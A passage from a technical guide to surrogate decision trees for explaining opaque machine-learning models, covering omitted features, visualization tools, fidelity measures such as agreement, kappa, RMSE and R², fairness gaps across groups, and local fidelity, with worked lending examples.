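| GUIDE | 5.2 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 0 |
| MOB | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| CTree | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0 |

At the lower correlations, none of the surrogates made the mistake. Loibl concluded that correlated features seem to cause fewer problems for surrogates than for trees trained on outcomes. This makes sense because a model's outputs contain none of the noise that makes two correlated features hard to tell apart. She found the same pattern after adding six irrelevant features to uncorrelated data. Among the trees trained on outcomes, 7% of SLIM's and 10% of GUIDE's split on at least one irrelevant feature, but none of the surrogates did.

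However, the opaque model in these tests was a linear regression to which Loibl had given the correct formula, including the interaction, so its outputs were almost free of error and easy for a model-based tree to copy. A boosted model or a neural network makes its own errors, which might bring the false splits back. The tests also concern which features interact, not whether the tree omits any, since *x*₁ does influence the output.

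A linear model can fail badly when its assumptions are wrong. In the earlier preferred-customer example, staff mark anyone who passes at least two of three checks, and the opaque model ignores the mark. If the opaque model's score is the fraction of checks passed, a linear model correctly gives each check a weight of one third and the mark a weight of zero. If the opaque model instead approves anyone who passes at least two checks, the mark matches every decision, so a linear model gives the mark a weight of 1 and each check a weight of zero. This fits the decisions perfectly, but the explanation is completely wrong, because switching the mark changes no decisions, while switching any one check reverses half of them.

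A milder problem is that the tree uses splits to approximate curved effects. Loibl tested this with a formula that had two curved effects and two interactions. With a linear model in each leaf, SLIM surrogates for an XGBoost model needed 20 leaves on average. Weighted by the number of cases passing through each split, 61% of the splitting was on features with curved effects and no interaction. With splines, which can bend, the trees needed about two leaves and never split to approximate a curve. Their R² on test data was also slightly higher (0.93 versus 0.90). However, a spline has no single weight to report, so readers have to interpret it from a graph.

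Some versions of SLIM drop weak terms from each leaf's equation to keep it short. A feature that is missing from the splits could then be missing from the equations too, so an analyst looking for omitted features should inspect the full equations before shortening them.

In a later extension of the approach, *GLEAMS* (2024) queries the model at points spread evenly over the range of the inputs. It splits a region only if a linear model fits it poorly and the region contains enough points for two leaves. Even spacing removes the correlation between features, but many of the points may not resemble real cases.

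In a broader comparison, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues applied 12 methods to simulated data and 67 benchmark data sets (*Interpreting Random Forests*, 2026). SLIM reproduced the forests' numerical predictions best overall. Other methods, including two that extract rules from the forest itself, did especially well at matching the features the forest used. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a surrogate can reproduce a forest's predictions closely while relying on different variables. The weights in a leaf are therefore a good source of candidate features, but the analyst still has to check those features by intervention.

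### Tools that display the cases at each node

A tree with 16 leaves and 20 features has 320 contrasts in its leaves alone, too many to read comfortably in a table. Several research groups have built software for exploring surrogate trees and rules, and some of it displays parts of a node profile.

Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, draw each node as a pie chart. The size of the pie represents the number of cases, and its segments show how the model classified them. Beside the tree, a table has one row for each leaf and one column for each feature. The tool also scores the features by their importance in the tree and by the share of splits that use them. Both scores come from the surrogate, so in the one-split lending tree the job would score zero on both, and nothing would indicate that the model uses it.

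Di Castro and Bertini tested the tool with five people who had machine learning experience, and all five answered every training question correctly. Two of them then spent almost an hour exploring a credit-risk model, and one used the pie charts to spot many outliers. Di Castro and Bertini call the work very preliminary.

*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* describes SuRE, a later tool by Bertini and colleagues. SuRE arranges rules in a tree and aligns the conditions on each feature in their own column. Each node shows the number of cases, the mix of outcomes and the classifier's errors. In a test of how well people could read the visualization, 24 students answered ten scored questions, and at least 22 got each question right.

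The researchers also watched seven practitioners from a bank use SuRE to describe a loan-default model. One participant identified important features by looking for columns with more and larger nodes. This is a reasonable way to read the surrogate, but it can't reveal a feature that the surrogate leaves out. The participants almost never considered more than two conditions at once, so a full profile would probably overwhelm them. A tool could instead list only the few largest contrasts at each node.

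Participants also often wanted to change a value and see whether the prediction changed. SuRE couldn't do this, but the researchers hoped to add it. The feature would be close to an intervention test if the tool sent the changed record to the opaque model and not just to the surrogate.

*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that explains a model with a set of one-split trees that vote. A user can move a split's threshold over a histogram of the data and see which cases change sides. Moving the threshold changes the surrogate, so the user sees what the surrogate would do differently, not how the model would respond to a different input.

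Five experts tried DeforestVis in interviews of about 90 minutes. Their feedback was generally positive, but two found the learning curve steep. One suggested comparing the distributions from the model with those in the actual data, which resembles step 3 of the procedure above. Two worried about data sets with many features. They were reassured that the method creates splits only for important features, but masking is a reason to doubt this.

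*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes MUSE, a system that lets the reader choose features in advance. MUSE uses these features to define subgroups and gives separate rules for the model's behaviour in each. A doctor who suspects that a depression model treats smokers differently can ask for subgroups based on smoking, even if an ordinary surrogate would never split on smoking. The rules still describe associations, so they have the same weakness as contrasts.

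In an online study with 33 people, participants who used MUSE's standard explanation answered 94.5% of questions correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two other kinds of rules. Another 11 people, who saw explanations built around the features in each question, got 98.3% right and took 78 seconds per question instead of 160. The researchers marked the answers against the explanation, not the neural network it described. They also chose the relevant features for the participants, whereas someone looking for an omitted feature doesn't know which features to ask about.

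None of these studies asked people to find a feature that a surrogate had left out, or compared readers who had node profiles with readers who didn't. They therefore offer worked examples but no direct evidence that profiles help readers find omitted features. This would be simple to test. Researchers could build a model from a known formula, train a surrogate that omits some of its features, give profiles to half the participants, and ask everyone which features the model uses.

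### Small nodes and many comparisons

In a small node, chance alone can produce a large contrast. Suppose 1,000 cases fall evenly into 16 leaves, or about 62 in each. In one leaf, the model approves half the cases, and an unrelated feature divides them into two groups of 31. The standard error of the difference in approval rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/31 + 1/31)) = 0.13,

so about one time in 20 the contrast will be larger than 25 percentage points, even though the feature has nothing to do with the decisions.

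With 20 features in each of the 16 leaves, the analyst makes 320 comparisons. If none of the features mattered, about 16 would still pass a test at the 5% level. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. MOB and CTree use one when they choose splits. With this correction, a contrast in this example would have to reach about 48 points to pass, and many real effects are smaller.

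A lenient threshold makes more sense for finding omitted features, because a false alarm only adds the queries needed to test it. Testing 16 false alarms in leaves of 62 cases would take about 1,000 queries. The intervention test then removes the false alarms if the model always gives the same output for the same record. If its outputs are partly random, the analyst should query the unchanged records twice to see how much the outputs vary.

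The size of the smaller group matters as much as the size of the node. In the clean-record branch, the job contrast depends on the 50 people without a steady job. In the earlier file of 900 applicants, the payment and job columns always match, so that branch has nobody without a steady job and the contrast can't be calculated. A linear model can't separate the two features either. The profile reveals the problem, because 100% of one branch and 0% of the other have a steady job. An intervention test still finds the effect, as shuffling did.

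### Interactions inside a node

An average can hide an effect that differs between people. In the guarantor example, the model requires a guarantor only from applicants under 21, and the one-split tree uses only the payment record. Among the 500 applicants with a clean record, the model approves all of those with a guarantor and 96% of those without. This small difference of four percentage points comes entirely from 20 young applicants, whose approval depends entirely on having a guarantor.

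In the exclusive-or example, changing a short loan to a long one turns a refusal into an approval for every existing customer and an approval into a refusal for every new one. These changes cancel, so the contrast and the average effect in the intervention test are both zero. The analyst should therefore also record the average size of the change regardless of direction, or the share of decisions that change, which is 100% in this example.

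She can then profile the effects by noting how the output changed for each case in the node when she switched the feature, and comparing the cases where it changed with those where it didn't. In the guarantor example, the output changes for 20 of the 500 cases, all of them under 21. In the exclusive-or example, the output moves towards approval only for existing customers. She can therefore identify the other feature in the interaction without searching through every pair.

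Sometimes switching features one at a time has no effect. Suppose a model approves anyone who has savings or a guarantor, and everyone in a node has both. Removing either one changes no decisions, so neither feature appears to have any influence, but removing both reverses every decision. An analyst who suspects that one feature can substitute for another should switch them together as well as separately.

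*Function Trees* (2024) describes another way to look for interactions. The method fits a surrogate to the model's outputs and lists the largest effects of single features and of combinations. An analyst could apply it to the cases in one node, but the list is only as reliable as the surrogate's fit, and a small node may have too few cases for a good fit.

### Features nobody recorded

A profile can show signs of a feature that is missing from the file. If the original lending file lacked the job column, the clean-record branch's scores would still have the same gap, but no recorded feature would explain it.

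A contrast without an effect is another possible sign of an omitted feature. In the version where home ownership is correlated with the job, owners score 0.11 higher than non-owners, but switching home ownership doesn't change the score. Something else that differs between the two groups must cause the contrast. If the contrast remains among applicants who match on every other recorded feature, the model is probably using a feature the analyst doesn't have. She can't test that feature by intervention until she obtains the column and can control the value the model receives.

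If a lender never asks about ethnicity, the model doesn't have it as an input and can't respond to it, so ethnicity isn't an omitted feature of the surrogate. But a branch may still consist mostly of one ethnic group, and the profile won't show this unless someone collects the information separately.

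## Measuring fidelity

A node profile shows which applicants a surrogate tree and the opaque model treat differently. Fidelity measures how often, or by how much, the two differ across a whole set of cases. There is no standard way to calculate it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways of evaluating explanations, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Eighteen of these directly concern fidelity, more than any other quality. The review defines fidelity broadly, as how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. For surrogate models, though, by far the most common fidelity measure is "output faithfulness", which comes from 34 publications. Only three propose a measure of "internal faithfulness".

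Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, give a general formula that covers most comparisons of outputs:

fidelity = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *h*(*x*ᵢ)),

where *x*₁ to *x*_N are the test cases and *L* is a rule for comparing two outputs. The result depends on both the rule and the cases.

### Which cases to test

Fidelity measured on the tree's training cases is usually too high, because the algorithm chose the splits to fit those cases. The problem is worst in deep trees with small leaves. The analyst therefore needs held-out cases, and two sets of them if she also has to choose the tree's depth. If she tries ten depths on one set and keeps the best, that tree's score on the same set is partly luck. Balagopalan and colleagues used 50% of each data set to train the opaque model, 30% to train the surrogate, 10% to choose the surrogate's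 settings and 10% to measure fidelity.

A fidelity figure also applies only to the population used to measure it. The one-split lending tree gives a score of 0.91 to applicants with a clean payment record and 0.09 to everyone else. Among the lender's real applicants, it explains 91% of the variance in the model's scores. Among invented applicants whose features are drawn independently, the same tree explains only 35%. Payment record and job are correlated among the real applicants but not among the invented ones, so for the invented applicants the payment record is a poor substitute for the job.

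The analyst should name the population on which fidelity was measured, for example "applications received between March and June". If the mix of applicants changes later, fidelity can fall even if the tree and the model stay the same. Testing on both real cases and cases whose feature values are drawn independently takes little extra work and can help find omitted features. A large drop in fidelity from the real cases to the independently drawn ones suggests that the tree relies on a correlation that the model does not.

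### Comparing decisions

When the outputs are decisions, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which the tree and the model give the same answer. In the income-and-debts example, the model approves applicants who have both sufficient income and low debts, and the one-split tree approves everyone with sufficient income. For 1,000 applicants, the decisions are:

| | Model approves | Model refuses | Total |
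|---|---|---|---|
| Tree approves | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Tree refuses | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The tree and the model agree on 880 of 1,000 applicants, or 88%. A tree with no splits that refused everyone would agree with the model 72% of the time. An agreement rate means little without this baseline, which is the share of applicants who receive the model's most common decision.

Cohen's kappa builds in an adjustment for agreement by chance:

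κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if the tree and the model decided independently, each at its own approval rate. The tree approves 40% of applicants and the model 28%, so *p*ₑ = 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.544, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.544)/(1 − 0.544) = 0.74. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the tree that refuses everyone.

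Kappa is most useful when one decision is much more common than the other. The tree in the guarantor example agrees with its model in 99% of cases and has a kappa of 0.98. If another model refused 99% of applicants, a tree that refused everyone would also reach 99% agreement, but its kappa would be 0. The agreement rate is still easier to interpret for someone who wants to know how often the tree will mispredict the model's decision.

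Neither figure shows which kind of mistake the tree makes, but the analyst can find out by calculating agreement separately for each class. The tree approves all 280 applicants that the model approves, and refuses 600 (83%) of the 720 that the model refuses. These percentages are useful to someone who starts from the model's decisions and wants to know how well the tree reproduces them.

A person who has only the tree needs to know how often the model agrees with each of the tree's decisions. When the tree refuses an applicant, the model always does too. When the tree approves an applicant, the model agrees only 70% of the time, so someone who expects a loan based on this tree has a 30% chance of being refused.

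The test cases are a sample, so each rate also needs an interval. For an agreement rate *p* measured on *N* randomly chosen cases, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

If the surrogate agrees with the model on 88% of 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 90%, or ±2 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take about 4,060 cases.

The formula fails when agreement is perfect, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A better rule for this case is that the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases checked. After 600 tree refusals without a disagreement, the analyst can claim that the rate is below 0.5%.

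These intervals account only for the random choice of test cases, not for a new population or the different tree the analyst might get by repeating the whole procedure.

Comparing two trees on the same test cases requires counting the cases where only one of them matches the model. Suppose the first tree matches the model on 880 of 1,000 applicants and the second on 900. If only the second tree matches on 25 applicants and only the first on 5, the difference of 20 has a standard error of about √30 ≈ 5.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If those counts are 120 and 100, the standard error is about √220 ≈ 15, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

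### Comparing scores

When the outputs are numerical scores, the root mean squared error (RMSE) gives the typical size of the difference:

RMSE = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ᵢ))²].

R² compares the squared errors with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ᵢ))² / Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f̄*)²,

where *f̄* is the model's average score on the test cases. An R² of 1 means that the tree reproduces every score. An R² of 0 means that it does no better than giving everyone the average.

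The one-split lending tree has an RMSE of 0.13 and an R² of 0.91. For comparison, giving everyone the average score of 0.5 produces an RMSE of 0.43.

RMSE suits a reader who knows what a difference in score means in practice. If a lender charges a higher interest rate for every 0.1 drop in score, an error of 0.13 can change a borrower's rate. R² has no units, which makes it easier to compare surrogates for models with different scales, but it depends on how much the scores vary in the test population. A tree can have the same RMSE in two populations and a much lower R² in the one whose scores vary less.

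For the same reason, R² is useless inside a single leaf. The tree gives every case there the same score, so R² is zero on the training cases and about zero or slightly negative on new ones, however close that score is to the model's. The RMSE is still 0.13 in either leaf of the lending tree.

Errors can be very uneven even within a leaf. The tree's RMSE is only 0.06 for the 900 applicants whose payment record and job match, but 0.36 for the other 100, which is nearly the full effect of the omitted job feature.

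### Groups that an average hides

Suppose a tree agrees with the model for 97% of applicants in a group that makes up 95% of the population, but for only 40% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94.

A report of 94% fidelity would be correct, but for one person in twenty, the tree would be less reliable than a coin toss.

The analyst should therefore report fidelity for each leaf and each group she cares about, along with the number of test cases in each. In the income-and-debts tree, agreement is 100% in the insufficient-income leaf but only 70% in the other leaf, so she should look for a missing feature there.

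Small groups need larger samples. A random test set of 1,000 would include about 50 people from the group that makes up 5% of the population, so the interval around 40% would be ±14 points. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but a test set of 200 would include only about ten. She can query the model on extra people from the group, then weight each group by its true share when she calculates the overall rate.

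To look for groups she hasn't thought of, she can train a second small tree to predict where the first one disagrees with the model. In the income-and-debts example, this tree would pick out applicants with sufficient income and high debts. She should check any group it finds on fresh cases, because a search through many groups will find some with high disagreement just by chance.

#### When the tree hides unequal treatment

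Differences in fidelity can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose half the applicants in the income-and-debts example belong to group A and half to group B. In both groups, 40% have sufficient income. In group A, 90% have low debts, compared with 50% in group B. Within each group, having low debts is independent of income.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's approval rate | 36% | 20% |
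| Tree's approval rate | 40% | 40% |
| Agreement between tree and model | 96% | 80% |

The model approves group A at nearly twice the rate of group B, but the tree approves both at the same rate, so someone who used the tree to check for unequal treatment would find none.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each approval counts as 1 and each refusal as 0, the average of *h* − *f* within a group, called the mean residual, is 0.04 for group A and 0.20 for group B. The difference, 0.16, is exactly how far the tree misstates the 16-point gap in approval rates. This follows because the tree's average output in each group is the model's average output plus the mean residual, and subtracting one group from the other gives the result.

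A tree can have a mean residual of zero for a group and still disagree with the model about individual members. If it approves ten people the model refuses and refuses ten the model approves, the residuals cancel, but all 20 disagreements lower the agreement rate. Equal mean residuals in two groups show that the tree preserves the gap in approval rates, but it may still match the model's individual decisions less often in one group than in the other.

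The paper also defines two summary measures. The first is overall fidelity minus the fidelity of the group with the lowest fidelity, here 88 − 80 = 8 points. The second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, here 16 points.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that students thought simplified decision-tree explanations were fairer than explanations of a complex model, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased. A simple tree may therefore reassure people for reasons unrelated to how the model treats them.

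#### Gaps in real data

In their 2022 experiments, Balagopalan and colleagues used four data sets, on incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each, then trained small decision trees and other surrogates to copy them. They didn't give the models the sex or race labels that defined the groups unless an experiment called for it.

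The trees' agreement in the worst-served group was 0 to 11.5 points below the average. The two largest gaps, 3.7 and 11.5 points, were between racial groups in the bar-exam data. In the other three data sets, no gap was larger than 1.5 points.

The 11.5-point gap is probably less certain than it looks. The test set had about 2,000 students in five groups, so some groups may have been small, and the worst of five noisy figures tends to look worse than it really is. The paper reports that the gaps are significantly greater than zero, but their sizes are more informative, because neither summary measure can be negative, which makes that test easy to pass.

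The fidelity gap between men and women also depended on the measure. In the intensive-care data, the tree's rate of agreement with the logistic regression differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes, but its AUROC differed by 8.1 points. AUROC here is the chance that the tree ranks a patient the regression predicts will die above one it predicts will survive. Most patients survive, so the agreement rate mainly reflects easy cases.

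Training the tree on equal numbers from each group didn't consistently reduce the gaps. The worst-served group also wasn't always a minority, so an analyst can't assume she knows which group to check.

Newer work has found similar problems in other kinds of explanation. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) studied six methods that score each word by its importance to a language model's prediction. Across five models, every method could show significant differences between male and female inputs. One test removed the words an explanation marked as important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The differences remained in models trained only on balanced data, so the researchers attribute them mainly to the explanation methods. This is only indirect evidence about surrogate trees, because these methods explain single predictions about text.

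*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that such gaps could lead people to trust a model's predictions more for some groups than for others, so that the groups don't benefit equally from the model.

### Fidelity and predictive accuracy

Even a high agreement rate leaves a wide range of possible accuracies for the tree. Suppose a model predicts whether borrowers will repay and is right about 90% of them, and a tree agrees with the model on 88% of all borrowers. The tree's accuracy could be as low as 78%, if the model was right in every disagreement, or as high as 98%, if the disagreements include every borrower the model was wrong about.

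In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict costs in a medical insurance dataset, then trained a linear model to copy the network. This linear surrogate had high fidelity, with an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs. He also compared both models with a second linear model trained directly on the costs.

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
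| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate for the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate predicted costs worse than a linear model trained without the network. The network explained nine percentage points more of the variance in costs than that linear model did. The surrogate failed to reproduce 8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and that 8% could have included most of what made the network better.

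The surrogate could hardly have outperformed the baseline because, apart from sampling error, no linear model predicts costs better than the best one trained on the costs themselves. The size of the shortfall is therefore more interesting than its existence. Eshbaugh writes in the abstract that surrogates did worse than the baseline in several cases, but the insurance surrogate is the only one in the paper's results that clearly did.

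Surrogate trees don't always have this disadvantage. For example, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's, which were trained on the outcomes. Both algorithms are greedy, so training on a model's less noisy outputs or on extra cases can produce a better tree.

Eshbaugh also tested fidelity on California house prices, training the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and testing them separately on the middle, the poorest 10% and the richest 10%. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest group, but the network predicted prices much less accurately in the richest group. The surrogate's RMSE against actual prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle and 0.086 lower among the richest. In the poorest group, fidelity fell to 0.29, a difference that an overall figure could also hide.

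An analyst who has the true outcomes should report accuracy alongside fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues also advise comparing the surrogate with a readable model trained directly on the data. If that model predicts as well as the opaque one, the opaque model may be unnecessary.

### Fidelity near one case

A refused applicant may care less about average fidelity than about whether the tree matches the model on cases like hers. Local fidelity measures this by comparing the two on cases close to a particular one.

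Many local methods build on LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes altered copies of one record, queries *f* on them, and fits a small linear model that gives more weight to the closer copies. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, adapt this to surrogate trees. If *x*′ is an altered copy and *w*(*x*′) is its weight, the local error is

Σ *w*(*x*′)[*f*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*′)]² / Σ *w*(*x*′).

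The same formula works for a global tree. An applicant in the lending example has a clean payment record, a steady job and savings, and owns a home. Her record and four copies of it, each with one entry switched, carry equal weight.

| Record | Model's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| No steady job | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| No savings | 0.9 | 0.91 |
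| No home | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The RMSE for these five records is 0.24, compared with 0.13 across all real applicants. R² is −0.28. A negative R² means that the surrogate does worse than a constant guess (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*). Here, giving all five records their average score of 0.8 would be more accurate than using the tree.

The two largest errors come from the omitted job feature. The tree misses the drop in the model's output when the applicant loses her job, and it predicts too large a drop when her payment record changes. Few real applicants have only one of these changes, so the tree's average error on them is smaller.

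A surrogate built for one neighbourhood should fit it better, but often still misses much of the model's behaviour there. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained a neural network on eight data sets, fitting a separate surrogate around each test case. The average R² for ordinary trees ranged from 0.40 on a wine data set to 0.89 on California house prices. Trees did better than linear surrogates on six of the eight data sets. The paper's own method replaces a tree's sharp cut-offs with gradual ones and beat ordinary trees on all eight, with an R² between 0.52 and 0.96.

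#### The size of the neighbourhood

Measured local fidelity also depends on the size of the neighbourhood around each case. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured RMSE on 50,000 generated cases around each real one, using neighbourhoods of six widths. For a random forest predicting diabetes, LIME's RMSE rose from 0.07 at the narrowest width to 0.42 at the widest.

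Wider neighbourhoods don't always have larger errors. As the neighbourhood widened, LIME's error for a simple probabilistic model of liver disease rose from 0.05 to 0.45, then fell to 0.02 at the largest width. This may be because the model gives nearly the same output for most distant cases, which makes those outputs easy to copy.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that LIME's default width, which grows with the number of features, is too large to count as local. Their own surrogate joins straight-line pieces to follow curves, and its error was on average 32% lower than that of the better of two rival methods. They say it had the lowest error in every setting, but in their results a rival did slightly better in one setting and clearly better in another. Anyone who reports local fidelity should state the width and how they made the neighbouring cases.

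#### When perfect fidelity is possible

Sokol and Flach's tree method can guarantee perfect fidelity under certain conditions, which a later paper, *LIMETREE* (2025), sets out in full. The method divides an image into *d* segments, each either visible or blacked out, so there are 2ᵈ possible versions of the image. A tree with one leaf per version can store the model's output for each and so match the model exactly.

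This requires the model to give the same output whenever it receives the same image, and each pattern of visible segments to correspond to exactly one image. There must also be few segments, because three need only eight leaves but ten need 1,024, too many to read comfortably.

A smaller tree can have a more limited guarantee. For each leaf, the method finds the version of the image with the fewest segments removed and replaces the leaf's average with the model's output for that version. Rules taken from the tree are then exact for those versions, but the model may give different outputs for other versions that reach the same leaf.

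The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary tables with numerical features. The method sorts incomes into bands, for example, so many different records share a pattern, and the model may score them differently. A table with only yes-or-no features, like the one in the lending example, wouldn't have this problem. In the paper's experiments, complete trees had perfect fidelity for images but not for tables. Even for images, the guarantee applies only to versions of the one image being explained.

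### How much fidelity is enough

Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation. They suggest comparing scores with those of simple or random baselines. This shows whether a tree scores better than the baselines, but not whether it is good enough to use.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected to the whole approach. As Balagopalan and colleagues summarise her argument, an explanation is by definition wrong wherever it disagrees with the model. For high-stakes decisions, she advises using a model that people can read instead.

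The objection is strongest when someone is owed a reason for a particular decision. Of 1,000 applicants, the income-and-debts tree approves 120 whom the model refused. The tree gives these people no reason for the refusal, and its agreement with the model on the other 88% of applicants doesn't help them. Someone who has only the tree also can't tell which of its 400 approvals are wrong.

A surrogate with a known error rate can still be good enough for a stated purpose. Suppose an adviser wants to warn people who are certain to be refused, so that they don't waste an application fee. The tree suits this purpose well, because the model also refused all 600 test applicants whom the tree refused. It is poorly suited to telling people that they will get a loan, because the model refused 30% of the applicants whom the tree approved. The overall agreement of 88% doesn't distinguish between these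 uses, so the analyst should choose a measure and a minimum acceptable level for each use before seeing the results.

This reply depends on people knowing the error rate. *LIMETREE* recommends always telling recipients how faithful an explanation is, especially when the stakes are high. For the income-and-debts tree, a useful statement would be "Of last year's applicants whom this tree approves, the lender refused three in ten." A single percentage for the whole tree would be much easier to misunderstand.

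Rudin's alternative also depends on who controls the model. A lender can replace its opaque model with a readable one, and should at least test whether that would reduce accuracy. An auditor usually can't replace the model, and a readable model of her own would predict repayment without explaining how the lender's model treats applicants. An imperfect surrogate may be the best short description available to her, as long as she queries the lender's model itself about individual cases.

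High fidelity is also weaker evidence of a good explanation when the algorithm built the tree to achieve it. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that, for explanations in general, a measure may stop being a reliable check once a method optimises for it. Testing on held-out cases addresses over-fitting, but it still measures only how well the tree matches the model's outputs, which is what the tree was trained to do. A tree can match those outputs while using different features from the model. The review found no measure that checks surrogates against a known correct answer, probably because several equivalent surrogates can describe the same model.

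## Testing whether the tree and the model use the same features

In the file of 900 applicants whose payment and job columns always match, a tree that splits on payments and savings reproduces every score, and so does a tree that splits on job and savings. The model's formula gives weight to both payments and job, but a reader of the first tree would conclude that the model ignores the job, and a reader of the second that it ignores the payment record. Both trees have perfect fidelity, and their fidelity would still be equal on another million applicants whose payment and job columns match.

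The trees give different scores only for people who aren't in the file. For an applicant with a clean record, no steady job and no savings, the model gives 0.5, the payments tree gives 0.9 and the job tree gives 0.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) shows with a small example that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still omit the only feature the model uses. A feature *x*₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. The model outputs 1 whenever *x*₂ is zero or more. An explanation that outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ is zero or more always agrees with the model, even though it doesn't use *x*₂. Fidelity is an average over the cases that occur, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal in all of them.

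Real features rarely match perfectly, but a near match causes almost the same problem. If payments and job agreed for 99% of applicants, the payments-and-savings tree would be wrong about only ten applicants in 1,000, and its R² would still be 0.99.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, worries that explanations of criminal justice models may use different features from the models themselves. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because these features are correlated with race, an explanation that predicts arrest from race can match such a model fairly well while misdescribing it. She thinks ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended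 on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and if a linear model fits the effect of age badly, its race term can pick up part of that effect. Rudin claims only that COMPAS may not use race, and outsiders can't determine whether it does without being able to query it.

It's less clear how common the problem is. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that explanation models "often" depend on different variables from the original, and discusses the same COMPAS case. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that seems a fair name for a surrogate tree that has passed only a fidelity check. The name matters because readers judge a model by the features they see. In a study of law students by Lakkaraju and Bastani, 9.1% of those shown a model that used race and gender trusted it, compared with 88% of those shown an explanation that had 98%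 fidelity but included neither feature.

### Breaking the correlation

To find out whether a tree relies on a correlation, the analyst needs records in which the correlation doesn't hold. If she can query the model, she can create test records in which payments and job vary independently. She runs these through both the model and the unchanged tree, then compares the tree's error relative to the model on these records with its error on real applicants.

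For the one-split lending tree, the result is easy to work out by hand. Only half of the invented applicants with a clean record have a steady job, so the model's average score for them is 0.75, while the tree still gives 0.91. The mean squared error is the square of that gap plus the variance due to job and savings:

(0.91 − 0.75)² + 0.4²/4 + 0.1²/4 = 0.0256 + 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.0681.

By symmetry, the missed-payments branch has the same error, so the RMSE for the invented applicants is 0.26, double the 0.13 for real applicants. The mean squared error is 0.0681 and the variance of the invented applicants' scores is 0.105, so R² is 1 − 0.0681/0.105 = 0.35, down from 0.91.

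A drop like this needs something to compare it with. The table adds two other trees grown on the same 1,000 real applicants.

| Features in the tree | R², real applicants | R², independent draws | RMSE, real applicants | RMSE, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Job | 0.86 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Payments and job | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three trees match the model reasonably well on real applicants. On the independent draws, the job tree does no better than giving everyone the average score, while the fidelity of the tree with both features barely changes.

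RMSE is safer to compare than R², which falls partly because the invented applicants' scores vary less than the real applicants' (0.105 against 0.185). If the invented scores varied as much as the real ones, the same errors would give the payments tree an R² of 0.63.

Breaking every correlation at once shows the analyst that something is wrong, but not which features are involved. To find them, she can shuffle one column at a time. Shuffling savings or home ownership leaves the payments tree's RMSE at 0.13, while shuffling either job or payments raises it to 0.26. She can then tell that the tree uses one of these two features in place of the other, but not which one it lacks.

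The test also misses any omission that doesn't depend on a correlation. In the income-and-debts example, the two features are independent among real applicants, so the one-split tree, which omits debts, agrees with the model in 88% of cases both before and after the analyst shuffles the debts column.

A drop also doesn't prove that a feature is missing. A tree can contain all the right features and still do badly on combinations that were rare in its training cases, because the prediction at the leaf for those combinations is based on only a few people.

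### Records that could not exist

Varying some features independently of each other produces impossible cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations, which may reflect the learning method more than anything the model learned from data.

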